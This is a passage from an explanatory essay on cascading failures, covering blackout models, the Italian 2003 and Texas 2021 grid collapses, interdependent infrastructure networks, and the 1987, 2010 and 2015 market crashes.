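3. A program adjusts the generators to meet demand within the lines' limits, and disconnects customers only if it has to.
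4. Each overloaded line may fail, with a set probability. If any do, the program repeats step 3.
5. If there was a blackout, the lines involved get slightly higher limits. The model also adds generators when spare generating capacity runs low.

In OPA, growing demand uses up the grid's spare capacity until blackouts become frequent and lead to upgrades. The upgrades restore spare capacity, so blackouts and further upgrades become rarer until demand catches up. This feedback holds the simulated grid just below its critical loading, an effect physicists call self-organised criticality. Their standard example is a sandpile, where grains added one at a time steepen the slope and avalanches of every size flatten it, so it stays near the same angle. On two test networks, OPA produced a distribution of blackout sizes close to NERC's.

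In one experiment with OPA, Dobson and colleagues prevented overloaded lines from failing whenever only a few were overloaded, as skilled operators might. Small blackouts became rarer, as expected, but large blackouts became more common once the simulated grid had settled into a new balance. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which leaves more fuel for a big one. If real grids behave this way, better local control could increase the risk of the largest failures unless planners also stop spare capacity from shrinking.

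Researchers dispute whether real grids behave this way. Carreras and colleagues ran a simulated sandpile with the same average frequency of avalanches as NERC's blackouts, and the avalanche and blackout sizes matched closely after rescaling. They also measured the Hurst exponent of the blackout series, which is 0.5 for unrelated events and higher if large values tend to follow large values. *Initial Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2000) had reported a value near 0.7, but the longer series lowered it to about 0.6, a fairly weak effect. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) found that real blackout data could be rescaled in space and time in the same way as earthquake data.

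Weron and Simonsen (2006), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned this account after analysing 19 years of North American data. Carreras and colleagues had found that blackouts had no seasonal pattern and that the waiting times between them had an exponential tail, as in the sandpile. Weron and Simonsen found that the number of blackouts depended on the season, and that long waits were more common than an exponential tail would give. Dobson and colleagues had also left open how close real grids are to the balance in their model. The OPA result on small blackouts is therefore a reason to check for side effects, but it is not good evidence that preventing small blackouts is a mistake.

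### Highly optimised tolerance

Careful design can also produce a power law, without any critical point. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle model a forest on a 32 by 32 grid. Sparks land more often in some places than in others, and a spark that hits a tree burns every tree connected to it. To save as many trees as possible, the planner puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common, which keeps fires there small. Where sparks are rare, the planner leaves large unbroken areas of trees, so the occasional fire there is large. The resulting fire sizes follow a power law even if the pattern of sparks does not.

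Dobson and colleagues describe how Stubna and Fowler applied this idea to NERC's data. In a simplified version, a blackout in region $i$ has a size inversely proportional to the protection $r_i$ that the region gets, and shocks strike there with probability $q_i$. A planner with a fixed total of protection will

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \frac{q_i}{r_i} \quad \text{subject to } \sum_i r_i = R.$$

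At the best solution, $r_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{q_i}$, so a shock that is 100 times rarer causes a blackout 10 times as large.

For example, suppose a utility has 11 units of protection for two regions and expects 100 shocks in region A for each one in region B. It should give 10 units to A and one to B. A blackout in B is then 10 times as large as one in A.

| Protection | Average blackout if the forecast is right | Average blackout if shocks are equally likely in both |
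|---|---|---|
| 10 units to A, 1 to B | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 5.5 units to each | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The optimised plan is better for the shocks the utility expected and three times worse if shocks become equally common in both regions. Carlson and Doyle argue that this combination is typical of engineered systems. Their model forest is also sensitive to design flaws, because one tree planted in a firebreak lets the fire through. Their example is the power grid, whose links and protective relays cope with most disturbances but sometimes turn a small event into a very expensive failure. The relay at Niagara in 1965 fits this description, since its setting guarded against a known kind of fault but not against growing load.

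Both accounts predict many large blackouts, so the distribution of blackout sizes alone is poor evidence for either. Carlson and Doyle warn against treating a power law as proof of criticality. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) adds that optimisation may produce a different kind of heavy tail, depending on what the designer optimises. Both accounts could easily be true of the same grid, but they suggest different precautions. If grids drift towards a critical loading, somebody has to protect their spare capacity from growing demand. If they are over-adapted to expected shocks, planners should test them against events they did not expect, including errors in the protection itself.

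### Overloads on a network map

None of these arguments identifies which component is most dangerous to lose. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, tried to answer this from a map of the network. They assume that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them, so a node's load $L_j$ is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

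$$C_j = (1 + \alpha)L_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the spare capacity. A node on 1,000 shortest paths with an $\alpha$ of 0.2 can carry 1,200. If another node fails and 300 of its paths move to this one, it fails too, and the model finds new shortest paths for the whole network.

The outcome depends on how unevenly load is spread across the network. Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few hubs have far more links than the rest. Losing a random node usually did little damage. But with an $\alpha$ of 0.2, removing one high-load node affected more than 60% of the network. Networks whose nodes all had three links suffered no cascade even with an $\alpha$ of 0.05.

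They also used a map of the western US grid with 4,941 nodes. Links are spread fairly evenly across its nodes, but load is not. Removing one high-load node shrank the largest connected part to less than half its original size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Removing a random node, or one chosen for its number of links, did not cause a large cascade.

In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter found that disconnecting selected nodes and links immediately after the first failure greatly reduced the size of the cascade. Load shedding similarly disconnects part of a network to protect the rest, as did the automatic generator trips at Massena in 1965. But choosing which nodes to disconnect requires information about the network that is not available at any single node.

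### Why network shape can mislead

A model based on shortest paths may move the load to the wrong place, because current divides among all the open paths. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, give a small example in which one node fails. Many network models would transfer its load to its two neighbours. Under the laws of electric circuits, the power flows through two other nodes, and one of the neighbours carries nothing.

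The question mattered in practice because two studies of the US grid disagreed. One concluded that attacks on high-load nodes do the most damage, and the other that attacks on low-load nodes can do more. Both had attracted attention from government and the media.

Hines and colleagues compared three measures of damage on 40 control areas in the eastern US grid and on a standard test network of 300 nodes. Two measures depended only on how the nodes were connected. These were the average distance between nodes and "connectivity loss", the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The third was the size of the blackout in a simulation that calculated power flows, tripped overloaded lines, and adjusted generators or disconnected customers to balance supply and demand. The researchers removed up to ten nodes at a time, at random or in order of the power the nodes carried, their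 number of links, or the number of shortest paths through them.

| Ten nodes removed | Average blackout in the power-flow simulation |
|---|---|
| Those carrying the most power | 72% |
| Random nodes | 20% |
| Those carrying the least power | 5% |

These results contradict the claim about low-load nodes, although that claim came from a study that measured load differently. The map-based measures reproduced the broad trend that targeted attacks do more damage than random failures, but they were much less useful for individual cases. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.48 over all the simulations, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. The most damaging kind of attack also depended on the measure. It targeted nodes on many shortest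 paths when judged by average distance, nodes with many links when judged by connectivity loss, and nodes carrying the most power in the simulation.

Hines and colleagues did not test Motter and Lai's cascade model, and removing nodes on many shortest paths caused large blackouts in the power-flow simulation too, so their results do not refute everything that Motter and Lai found. The results are still a good reason to distrust predictions about particular substations, or about how much spare capacity a real grid needs, when those predictions come from a map alone. The simulation is also limited because it uses a linear approximation of power flow that ignores changes in voltage, and low voltage helped to trip the Sammis–Star line in 2003.

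### Estimating the risk of a cascade

To use the branching ratio, an operator would have to estimate it from outage records. The simplest method is to sort failures into stages by time and divide the number after the first stage by the total. If a utility's records contain 100 initial line failures, followed by 30 in the second stage, 12 in the third and 5 in the last, the estimate is 47/147, or 0.32. Each initial failure led to an average of 1.47 failures, including itself.

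It is difficult to tell which failures caused others. A storm might bring down five lines in ten minutes without any of them overloading another, and the method would count four of those failures as consequences of the first. A cascade could also spread faster as it grows, as in 2003, and a single average would hide this. Chen and McCalley, whose study Dobson and colleagues describe, fitted a distribution to 20 years of North American incidents in which several lines failed, but a good fit to the number of failures doesn't establish that one caused another.

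Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2011) looked for warning signs in a grid's measurements. In *Topological models and critical slowing down*, they used a simple simulation and frequency data from the western blackout of 10 August 1996 to study whether a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a critical point. Their results were preliminary. Slower recovery would be a useful warning sign because, like frequency, it might give a local controller information about the whole system.

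*Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that researchers still disagree on how to measure the health of a network. The right measure depends on what the network does, and the network's response to damage depends on its structure, including whether it relies on another network. The most damaging set of failures is also hard to compute. A network of only 50 nodes has about $10^{15}$ possible sets, so an exhaustive search is impractical.

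*Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calculates how trouble in one controller changes the risk to the others. Its example is a group of autonomous agents, such as robots, that must agree on a meeting time. Each agent repeatedly moves its estimate of the time towards the others' estimates, which it receives after a delay $\tau$. Random disturbances keep pushing the estimates apart, and an agent fails if its estimate strays too far from the group's average.

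Delay makes this much more likely. In their formula, a pattern of disagreement that the agents correct at rate $\mu$ contributes an amount of variance proportional to

$$\frac{\cos(\mu\tau)}{\mu\,(1 - \sin(\mu\tau))}.$$

At $\mu\tau = 1$ this is 3.4 times the value without delay, and at 1.5 it is 28 times. It grows without limit as $\mu\tau$ approaches $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. Stronger links between agents raise $\mu$, so with a long delay they can make agreement worse.

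Liu and colleagues measure risk by the average deviation in the worst few per cent of outcomes, and recalculate it when another agent gets into difficulty. The correlation between two agents determines how much the risk changes. If two agents vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, learning that one is 10 minutes late raises the expected delay of the other by 8 minutes. The method can update these risks after each failure without repeating the whole calculation, which would help an operator monitoring a large system. The evidence so far consists of proofs and simulations. The model assumes that deviations follow a bell curve and that agents respond in proportion to them, whereas a relay does nothing until its limit is reached and then disconnects the whole line.

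## Infrastructures that depend on each other, 2001 to 2021

The models in the last section describe how a failure spreads through a single network, but real infrastructures depend on one another. A power station may burn gas delivered by electric compressors, and a grid operator controls distant substations over a communication network that needs electricity. Engineers call two infrastructures interdependent when each needs the other to work. Interdependence could make a blackout much more dangerous, because the loss of other services can deepen the blackout or delay the repair of the grid.

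### Four kinds of interdependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, distinguished four kinds:

- **Physical:** One infrastructure uses what another produces. Gas-fired power stations need gas, and many gas compressors need electricity.
- **Cyber:** One infrastructure needs information that another carries. An operator who opens switches by remote control needs a working communication link.
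- **Geographic:** Two infrastructures stand close enough for one event to damage both. A flood can reach a substation and a telephone exchange in the same street, even if neither needs the other.
- **Logical:** The connection runs through prices, laws or human decisions. During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, a cap on retail prices ruined the credit of large utilities, and some gas suppliers then refused to sell to them.

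An infrastructure may keep working for a while after another one it depends on fails. A telephone exchange with good batteries can work for hours after the power fails, which may be long enough for the grid to recover.

### Two networks that fail together

The best-known model of interdependence leaves out such delays. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which appeared in *Nature* the following year, imagine a network A of power stations and a network B of the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station. Unlike the load-redistribution models, this one has no loads or capacities. A node works as long as its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. A cascade then runs as follows:

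1. Remove a random share of the nodes in A, along with their partners in B.
2. In A, find the largest group of nodes that are still connected to one another. Every node outside this group fails, and so does its partner in B.
3. Do the same in B. Its links run differently, so the losses from step 2 may isolate nodes that were safe in A. Their partners in A fail too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no more losses.

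The survivors form the mutually connected part, whose nodes belong to the main group in both networks.

For example, suppose each network is a chain of six nodes, ordered 1–2–3–4–5–6 in A and 4–1–5–6–2–3 in B. Removing node 3 splits A, and nodes 1 and 2 fail because they are in the smaller piece. Their partners in B also fail, which isolates node 4 in B, so it fails too. Only nodes 5 and 6 survive. Without the dependence, losing node 3 would have left three nodes connected in A and five in B.

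### Why the collapse is sudden

For very large random networks, a short equation gives the outcome. Let $k$ be the mean number of links per node, $p$ the share of nodes left after the first removal, and $P$ the share that survives to the end. In a single network, a node survives if the first removal missed it and at least one of its links leads to the main group. The chance that none of its links does is $e^{-kP}$, so

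$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP}).$$

In a coupled pair, the node has to be connected to the main group in both networks, which squares the bracket:

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2.$$

When $P$ is small, the bracket is approximately $kP$. The first equation then becomes $P \approx pkP$, so a main group can exist only if $p$ is above $1/k$. Just above that threshold the group is tiny, and it grows smoothly as $p$ rises. The second equation squares the bracket, which makes the right-hand side much smaller than $P$ when $P$ is small. A tiny main group therefore cannot sustain itself, so the surviving part is either large or absent.

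To find the threshold for the pair, write $x = kP$ and rearrange the second equation to get $pk = x/(1-e^{-x})^2$. The right-hand side is never less than 2.4554, a value it reaches at $x = 1.2564$. The pair therefore collapses when $p$ falls below $2.4554/k$, and just before that, $1.2564/k$ of the nodes still work. (Buldyrev and colleagues' text has the same figures, although their abstract prints 2.445.)

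If nodes have four links on average, the thresholds are 25% for one network and 61.4% for a coupled pair:

| Nodes left after the first removal | Still working in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

(The first row is below 100% because a few nodes in a random network have no links to the main group to begin with.)

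Just below the threshold, the cascade can look as if it is ending. If the first removal leaves 60% of the nodes, the share still working after each later step is 53, 43, 39, 36, 34, 33, 31, 30, 28, 27, 25, 22, 18 and 11%, and then zero. In the middle of this sequence, each step removes less than 2% of the nodes. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, show the same long plateau and sudden drop in simulations with 128,000 nodes.

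Dependence between networks also removes an advantage of having hubs, the few nodes with many links. A single network with hubs usually survives random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node does.

The abrupt collapse requires strong dependence. Havlin and colleagues describe a version in which only some nodes need a partner, for example because emergency generators supply some of the computers. The networks still collapsed abruptly when 80% of nodes were dependent, but when only 10% were, they shrank gradually, much as a single network does.

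### The Italian blackout of 2003

The standard example for this model is the blackout that covered mainland Italy and Sicily on 28 September 2003. Havlin and colleagues attribute it to the coupling between the power and communication networks. They illustrate this by running the model on a map of Italy, with each communication server assigned to the nearest power station. In this simulation, which does not reconstruct the actual blackout, the failure of one power station spreads back and forth between the networks until more than half the system is down.

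The UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, carried out the official investigation. Its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to two lines in Switzerland. The first touched a tree at 03:01 and tripped, and the voltages at its two ends were then 42 degrees out of phase. An automatic device that protects nearby generators from the shock of reconnection blocked attempts to put the line back in service because its limit was 30 degrees.

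The line's load had moved to a second Swiss line, which could carry the extra current for only about 15 minutes. The Swiss coordination centre telephoned Rome at 03:11 and asked the operators there to cut Italy's imports by 300 MW, which took another ten minutes. The centre's own checklist called for Italy to stop the pumps refilling its hydroelectric reservoirs. Those pumps were using about 3,500 MW, and the operators could have shut them down in about five minutes. At 03:25 the second line sagged into a tree. The remaining lines into Italy were badly overloaded, and within about 12 seconds their relays had separated the country from the rest of the European grid.

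Italy then had two and a half minutes as an island:

| Change in the island before the collapse | Effect on the balance (MW) |
|---|---|
| Loss of imports | −6,650 |
| Generators trip | −7,530 |
| Relays disconnect pumps and customers | +10,900 |
| Governors raise output, and demand falls with frequency | +1,400 |
| Remaining shortage | about −1,900 |

Load shedding removed over 4,000 MW more than the country had lost in imports, so the isolated grid could have survived if its generators had stayed connected. Many tripped because the separation had pulled the voltage in northern Italy very low. Others tripped when they reached their own protection limits, including five whose low-frequency relays had settings UCTE considered too cautious. When the frequency reached 47.5 hertz, most of the remaining generators tripped. In May 1993, most of Italy had separated with a shortage of 4,100 MW, but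 the emergency plan held the frequency at about 48.8 hertz because there was no comparable loss of stability.

UCTE judged that the load-shedding plan had worked properly, although only about 85% of its medium-voltage relays functioned normally and many of the customers still using power at night were exempt. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) was more critical and discussed the misoperation of the automatic procedure. On either account, the collapse is much more like those of 1965 and August 2003 than like Buldyrev and colleagues' model.

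UCTE's four root causes are the failed reconnection, the operators' lack of urgency about the second line, the instability during separation, and possibly poor tree-cutting. None of these is a failure of communication equipment. The telephone worked, but people communicated badly. The Swiss centre maintained that it had told Rome about the lost line and the overload, Rome maintained that it had heard only the request for 300 MW, and neither side supplied a recording.

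Equipment failures did complicate restoration after the collapse. At 06:31, three hours into the blackout, a telecommunications network failure cut off all data to the control centre in Rome from the Florence area and the area north of Rome. At 08:50 the centre also lost data from the Naples and Palermo areas. Some of the data did not return until 13:17. Problems with remote control slowed the switching, and the operator had to send staff to operate important substations by hand. UCTE thought that the first loss of data had little effect on the restoration time, but that the later one complicated the work in the centre and south. The three-hour delay would be consistent with backup batteries running down. If so, the blackout disabled communications, and their loss then prolonged the blackout.

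That feedback loop is real, but it is weaker than the one in the model. In the model, a power station stops as soon as its computer does, and the blackout spreads to new places. In Italy, the communication failures came after the whole country had lost power, so they could make the blackout longer but not wider. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction and points out that governors and automatic load shedding mostly work without a communication network.

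### When links reduce the risk

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a link between networks can only do harm because it only passes on failure, whereas real links usually exist because they are useful. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models two networks that can share load, such as neighbouring power grids. It uses a network version of the sandpile model, in which a node with more grains of load than it can hold passes one to each neighbour.

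A few links between the two networks helped both, because each could absorb some of the other's excess load. In simulations, raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the risk of a cascade covering more than half of one network by 70%. Beyond that point the risk rose again. Extra links let more cascades spread from one network to the other, and they also increased the total load the two networks could hold, which made larger cascades possible.

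The best number of links for one network is therefore not the best for the pair. Each grid's owner has a reason to add links until that grid's risk of a large cascade is lowest, even though those links increase the largest cascades in the combined system. Here companies, rather than relays, are pursuing local objectives. If the two grids are unequal, the best number of links is also different for each. The sandpile model, like others that pass load only to neighbouring nodes, is only loosely related to electricity, so the direction of these effects is more believable than the figure of 7.5%.

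Korkali and colleagues tested the cyber kind of interdependence with a more physical model. They simulated a version of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, removed nodes at random, recalculated the power flows, and disconnected the most overloaded line at each step. A control centre could read the flows and order quick cuts in generation or demand, but only at nodes that it could reach over the communication network. They compared three assumptions about how failures cross between the two networks:

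| Version | Assumption | Effect of connecting more nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication equipment keeps working when the local power fails | Lower risk |
| Intermediate | A node that has lost half its load has a 50% chance of losing communications | Lower risk, but by less |
| Vulnerable | Generators and customers disconnect as soon as local communications fail | Higher risk |

Communication lowers the risk because it provides a controller that can act on the state of the whole system, which the town with three lines didn't have. The third version comes closest to Buldyrev and colleagues' assumption. Korkali and colleagues consider this version the least realistic, because substations usually have batteries and don't shut down when they lose contact with the control centre.

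The two favourable results may be somewhat optimistic, because the simulated control centre always chooses the best available action. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had working communications, but their alarm software had failed. The main lesson for designers is to decide what a controller does when it loses contact. A connection adds protection if the controller carries on under safe local rules, but it gives failures another way to spread if the controller stops.

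### Texas, February 2021

The physical interdependence of gas and electricity is harder to design away, because a gas-fired power station can't fall back on local rules when it has no fuel. Severe cold in February 2021 exposed this dependence in Texas, where an operator called ERCOT runs a separate grid covering most of the state. The danger was well known. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) listed this as the fourth cold spell in ten years to endanger the US grid, and reported that one in 2011 had also knocked out gas facilities.

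Across Texas and the neighbouring region, the cold affected 1,045 generating units, according to a summary of the official inquiry in Mayer Brown's *Making the Grid More Climate-Resilient* (2021). Most of them burned gas. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) put ERCOT's average loss of generation at 34,000 MW for more than two days, nearly half of its record winter demand. The most common cause was frozen equipment at the power stations, followed by fuel problems, which were mostly gas shortages.

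Gas production was already falling before ERCOT ordered any blackouts, partly because wells and processing plants had frozen. Early on 15 February, ERCOT told local utilities to start disconnecting customers, and some of the circuits they switched off supplied gas wells, compressors and processing plants. This further reduced the gas reaching power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse.

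Utilities normally spare hospitals and other critical users when they shed load, but most gas facilities were not on the lists of critical customers, so utilities treated circuits that powered gas compressors like any others. Some gas sites had also joined a scheme that paid customers to disconnect in an emergency. The sites earned money and ERCOT got quick reductions in demand, but disconnecting the sites put the fuel supply at risk. In June 2021, Texas passed a law requiring the state to identify critical gas facilities and map their links to the grid.

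The size of this feedback is uncertain. Freezing and other weather effects caused about 43% of the fall in gas production, and loss of power at gas sites caused a little over 20%. The second figure includes power cuts from lines that ice had brought down, so load shedding accounts for only part of it. Suppose, for illustration, that every 1,000 MW of load shedding stops enough gas for 200 MW of generation. Operators then have to disconnect another 200 MW, which removes a further 40 MW of generation, and so on. By the formula for the branching ratio, the total is 1,000/(1 − 0.2), or 1,250 MW. A loop like this makes a shortage considerably worse without leading to total collapse. In Texas, the cold did most of the damage directly by hitting the gas and power systems together, which is an example of geographic interdependence.

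The grid still came close to total collapse. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 15 February, generators were failing faster than utilities could disconnect customers, and frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. ERCOT's rules allowed relays to trip generators after nine minutes below that level, and the frequency stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. It bottomed out just above 59.3 hertz, where the first stage of automatic load shedding would have operated, so while the generators' timers ran, the grid depended on operators ordering further cuts by hand. If the nine minutes had run out, automatic load shedding might still have saved part of the grid as frequency fell further. A complete blackout could have taken much longer to recover from than Italy's, because several of the generators reserved for restarting the grid were out of service at times during the storm.

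The cuts reached 20,000 MW in Texas and 23,418 MW across the whole region, the largest deliberate load shedding in US history. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages so nobody lost power for long, but they had to cut so much load, and so many circuits were exempt, that too few circuits were left to rotate. According to the inquiry's figures in American City and County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, over 4.5 million Texans lost electricity, some for up to four days.

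The Texas Department of State Health Services counted 246 deaths from the storm. BuzzFeed News analyzed excess deaths and estimated about 700, with a wide margin of error. The blackout did not cause every death in the official count, which includes deaths in traffic accidents on icy roads. But about two-thirds of the 246 people died from exposure to the cold, and many homes had no heating because they had no electricity.

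## Trading algorithms and market-wide halts, 1987 to 2016

A stock exchange can halt trading for about a quarter of an hour while people work out what to do, an option ERCOT's operators did not have with the Texas grid. Financial markets also have many programs with narrow goals, and exchanges record the time of each trade to a fraction of a second, so the effects of both the programs and the halts are unusually well documented.

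### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Portfolio insurance was a strategy for limiting an investment fund's losses by selling stocks as prices fell. In one simple version, the fund sets a floor for its value and holds stocks worth a fixed multiple of the gap between its value and the floor. A fund with $100 million, a floor of $80 million and a multiple of 3 holds $60 million in stocks. If stocks fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and the gap shrinks to $14 million. The fund can now hold only $42 million in stocks, so it must sell $12 million of its remaining $54 million in stocks.

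This protects a single fund well if somebody buys what it sells, so each fund's protection depended on the others not selling at the same time. On 19 October 1987 many sold together, mostly through futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index. Their sales pushed prices down, which triggered more sales. The Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% that day.

Economists still dispute how much of the fall these sales caused. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that the insurers had sold only 0.2% of the market's total value. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that this comparison badly understates the effect of large sales in very active markets. Their formula, fitted to trades in individual stocks, predicts that the insurers' sales during the crash would lower prices by about 17%. Prices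 fell by 32%, so portfolio insurance would be responsible for about half of the fall. But the same formula predicts almost twice the fall that occurred in 1929, so it gives only a rough estimate.

In 1988 US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers. These halts stop all traders at once, unlike the circuit breakers on a power grid.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

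The best-known crash since then did not trigger the market-wide halts, because prices did not fall far enough. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes a market that was already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. By the afternoon, the value of orders waiting to buy the E-mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 stock index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

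At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program's goal was to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had traded partly by hand and used programs that also considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

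Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 9% of that, or 1,800, in the next. Fast traders buy these and resell them to one another until total volume reaches 40,000. The program then sells 3,600, although no long-term buyer has taken any of the first 1,800. If each contract changes hands $m$ times within a minute, it causes the program to sell another $0.09m$ contracts, which is the branching ratio. The feedback can sustain itself only if $m$ is above 11, so at lower values it speeds up the selling but does not run away.

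Much of the reselling came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold little at a time. They had bought a net 3,300 contracts, and from 2:41 they sold about 2,000 of them to return to their usual holdings.

| Time (EDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
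| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most individual stocks are back near their earlier prices |

The pause came from a safeguard against chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, and one sale can lower the price enough to activate the next. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange's software stopped trading if these orders were about to move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. For five seconds traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price.

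Individual stocks had a second crisis while the futures were recovering. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had set their programs to stop trading when prices moved past preset limits, so that staff could check the data and their losses. These limits resemble the relays that disconnect generators. Each firm avoided trading on prices that might be wrong, but when many withdrew at once, some stocks had almost no buyers left. Some orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder bids of a cent, and some orders to buy were filled at $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

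The New York Stock Exchange paused trading in some of these stocks, but other exchanges continued to trade them. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reported that orders moved to venues that may have had fewer buyers. Accenture's shares traded at one cent on those venues more than two minutes after the E-mini had resumed trading. CME Group had an interest in contrasting its own pause with other exchanges' rules, but a halt on one exchange could indeed push a stock's sellers towards thinner markets.

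### What caused the crash

Waddell & Reed objected that its order was too small to blame. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement in which the firm put its sales at about 1% of the day's volume. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula partly supports the objection, since it predicts that an order of this size would cause a fall of only 0.6%, and the actual fall was 5.1%. They suggest that the speed of the sale explains the difference.

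But the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in the next five and a half minutes, at more than twice the earlier average rate, while prices were rising. Fast selling by this program could therefore make prices fall only if there were also too few buyers.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of individual trading accounts to examine who was buying. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts by how the accounts traded in the three days before the crash. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. As prices fell, the statistical relation between their holdings and prices did not change significantly from the previous days, but it did for slower intermediaries.

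That finding does not mean the high-frequency traders were blameless. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. A program can do what it does every day and cause harm only when other buyers are missing. CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia made the same point about the technology in remarks reported by Opalesque: "The algorithms operated as programmed."

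US prosecutors later blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the exchange's books before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. He admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) tested whether orders as far from the current price as his affect later prices, and found little or no effect. It considered the official explanation, a large sale in a nervous market, to be sufficient. Sarao's admission was part of a legal settlement, so it is weaker evidence on this point than the order data.

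It is also uncertain how much the pause helped to end the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades were reaching the market up to 90 seconds late as prices fell, so traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data. Shortly after the pause, these reports began to be labeled as delayed, and the market then recovered. The pause may have been necessary for that correction but not enough to end the crash by itself.

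### Single-stock halts on 24 August 2015

After 2010, regulators extended pauses to individual stocks across all US exchanges. If a stock's price reached the edge of a moving band and stayed there, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

Both rules worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after heavy selling in China. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of nearly four each. Most of these products are funds that hold many stocks but trade like a single stock. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its stocks by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this while the fund is halted, and it is risky while some of its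 stocks are not trading, because nobody knows what those stocks are worth. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, as SEC chair Mary Jo White noted in remarks quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

The prices of these exchange-traded funds would have swung widely even without halts. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) found that orders near the current price were more than 90% below normal just after the opening. Many investors had also placed orders to sell at any price, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. The halts then blocked the trades that would normally have brought a fund's price back toward the value of its holdings.

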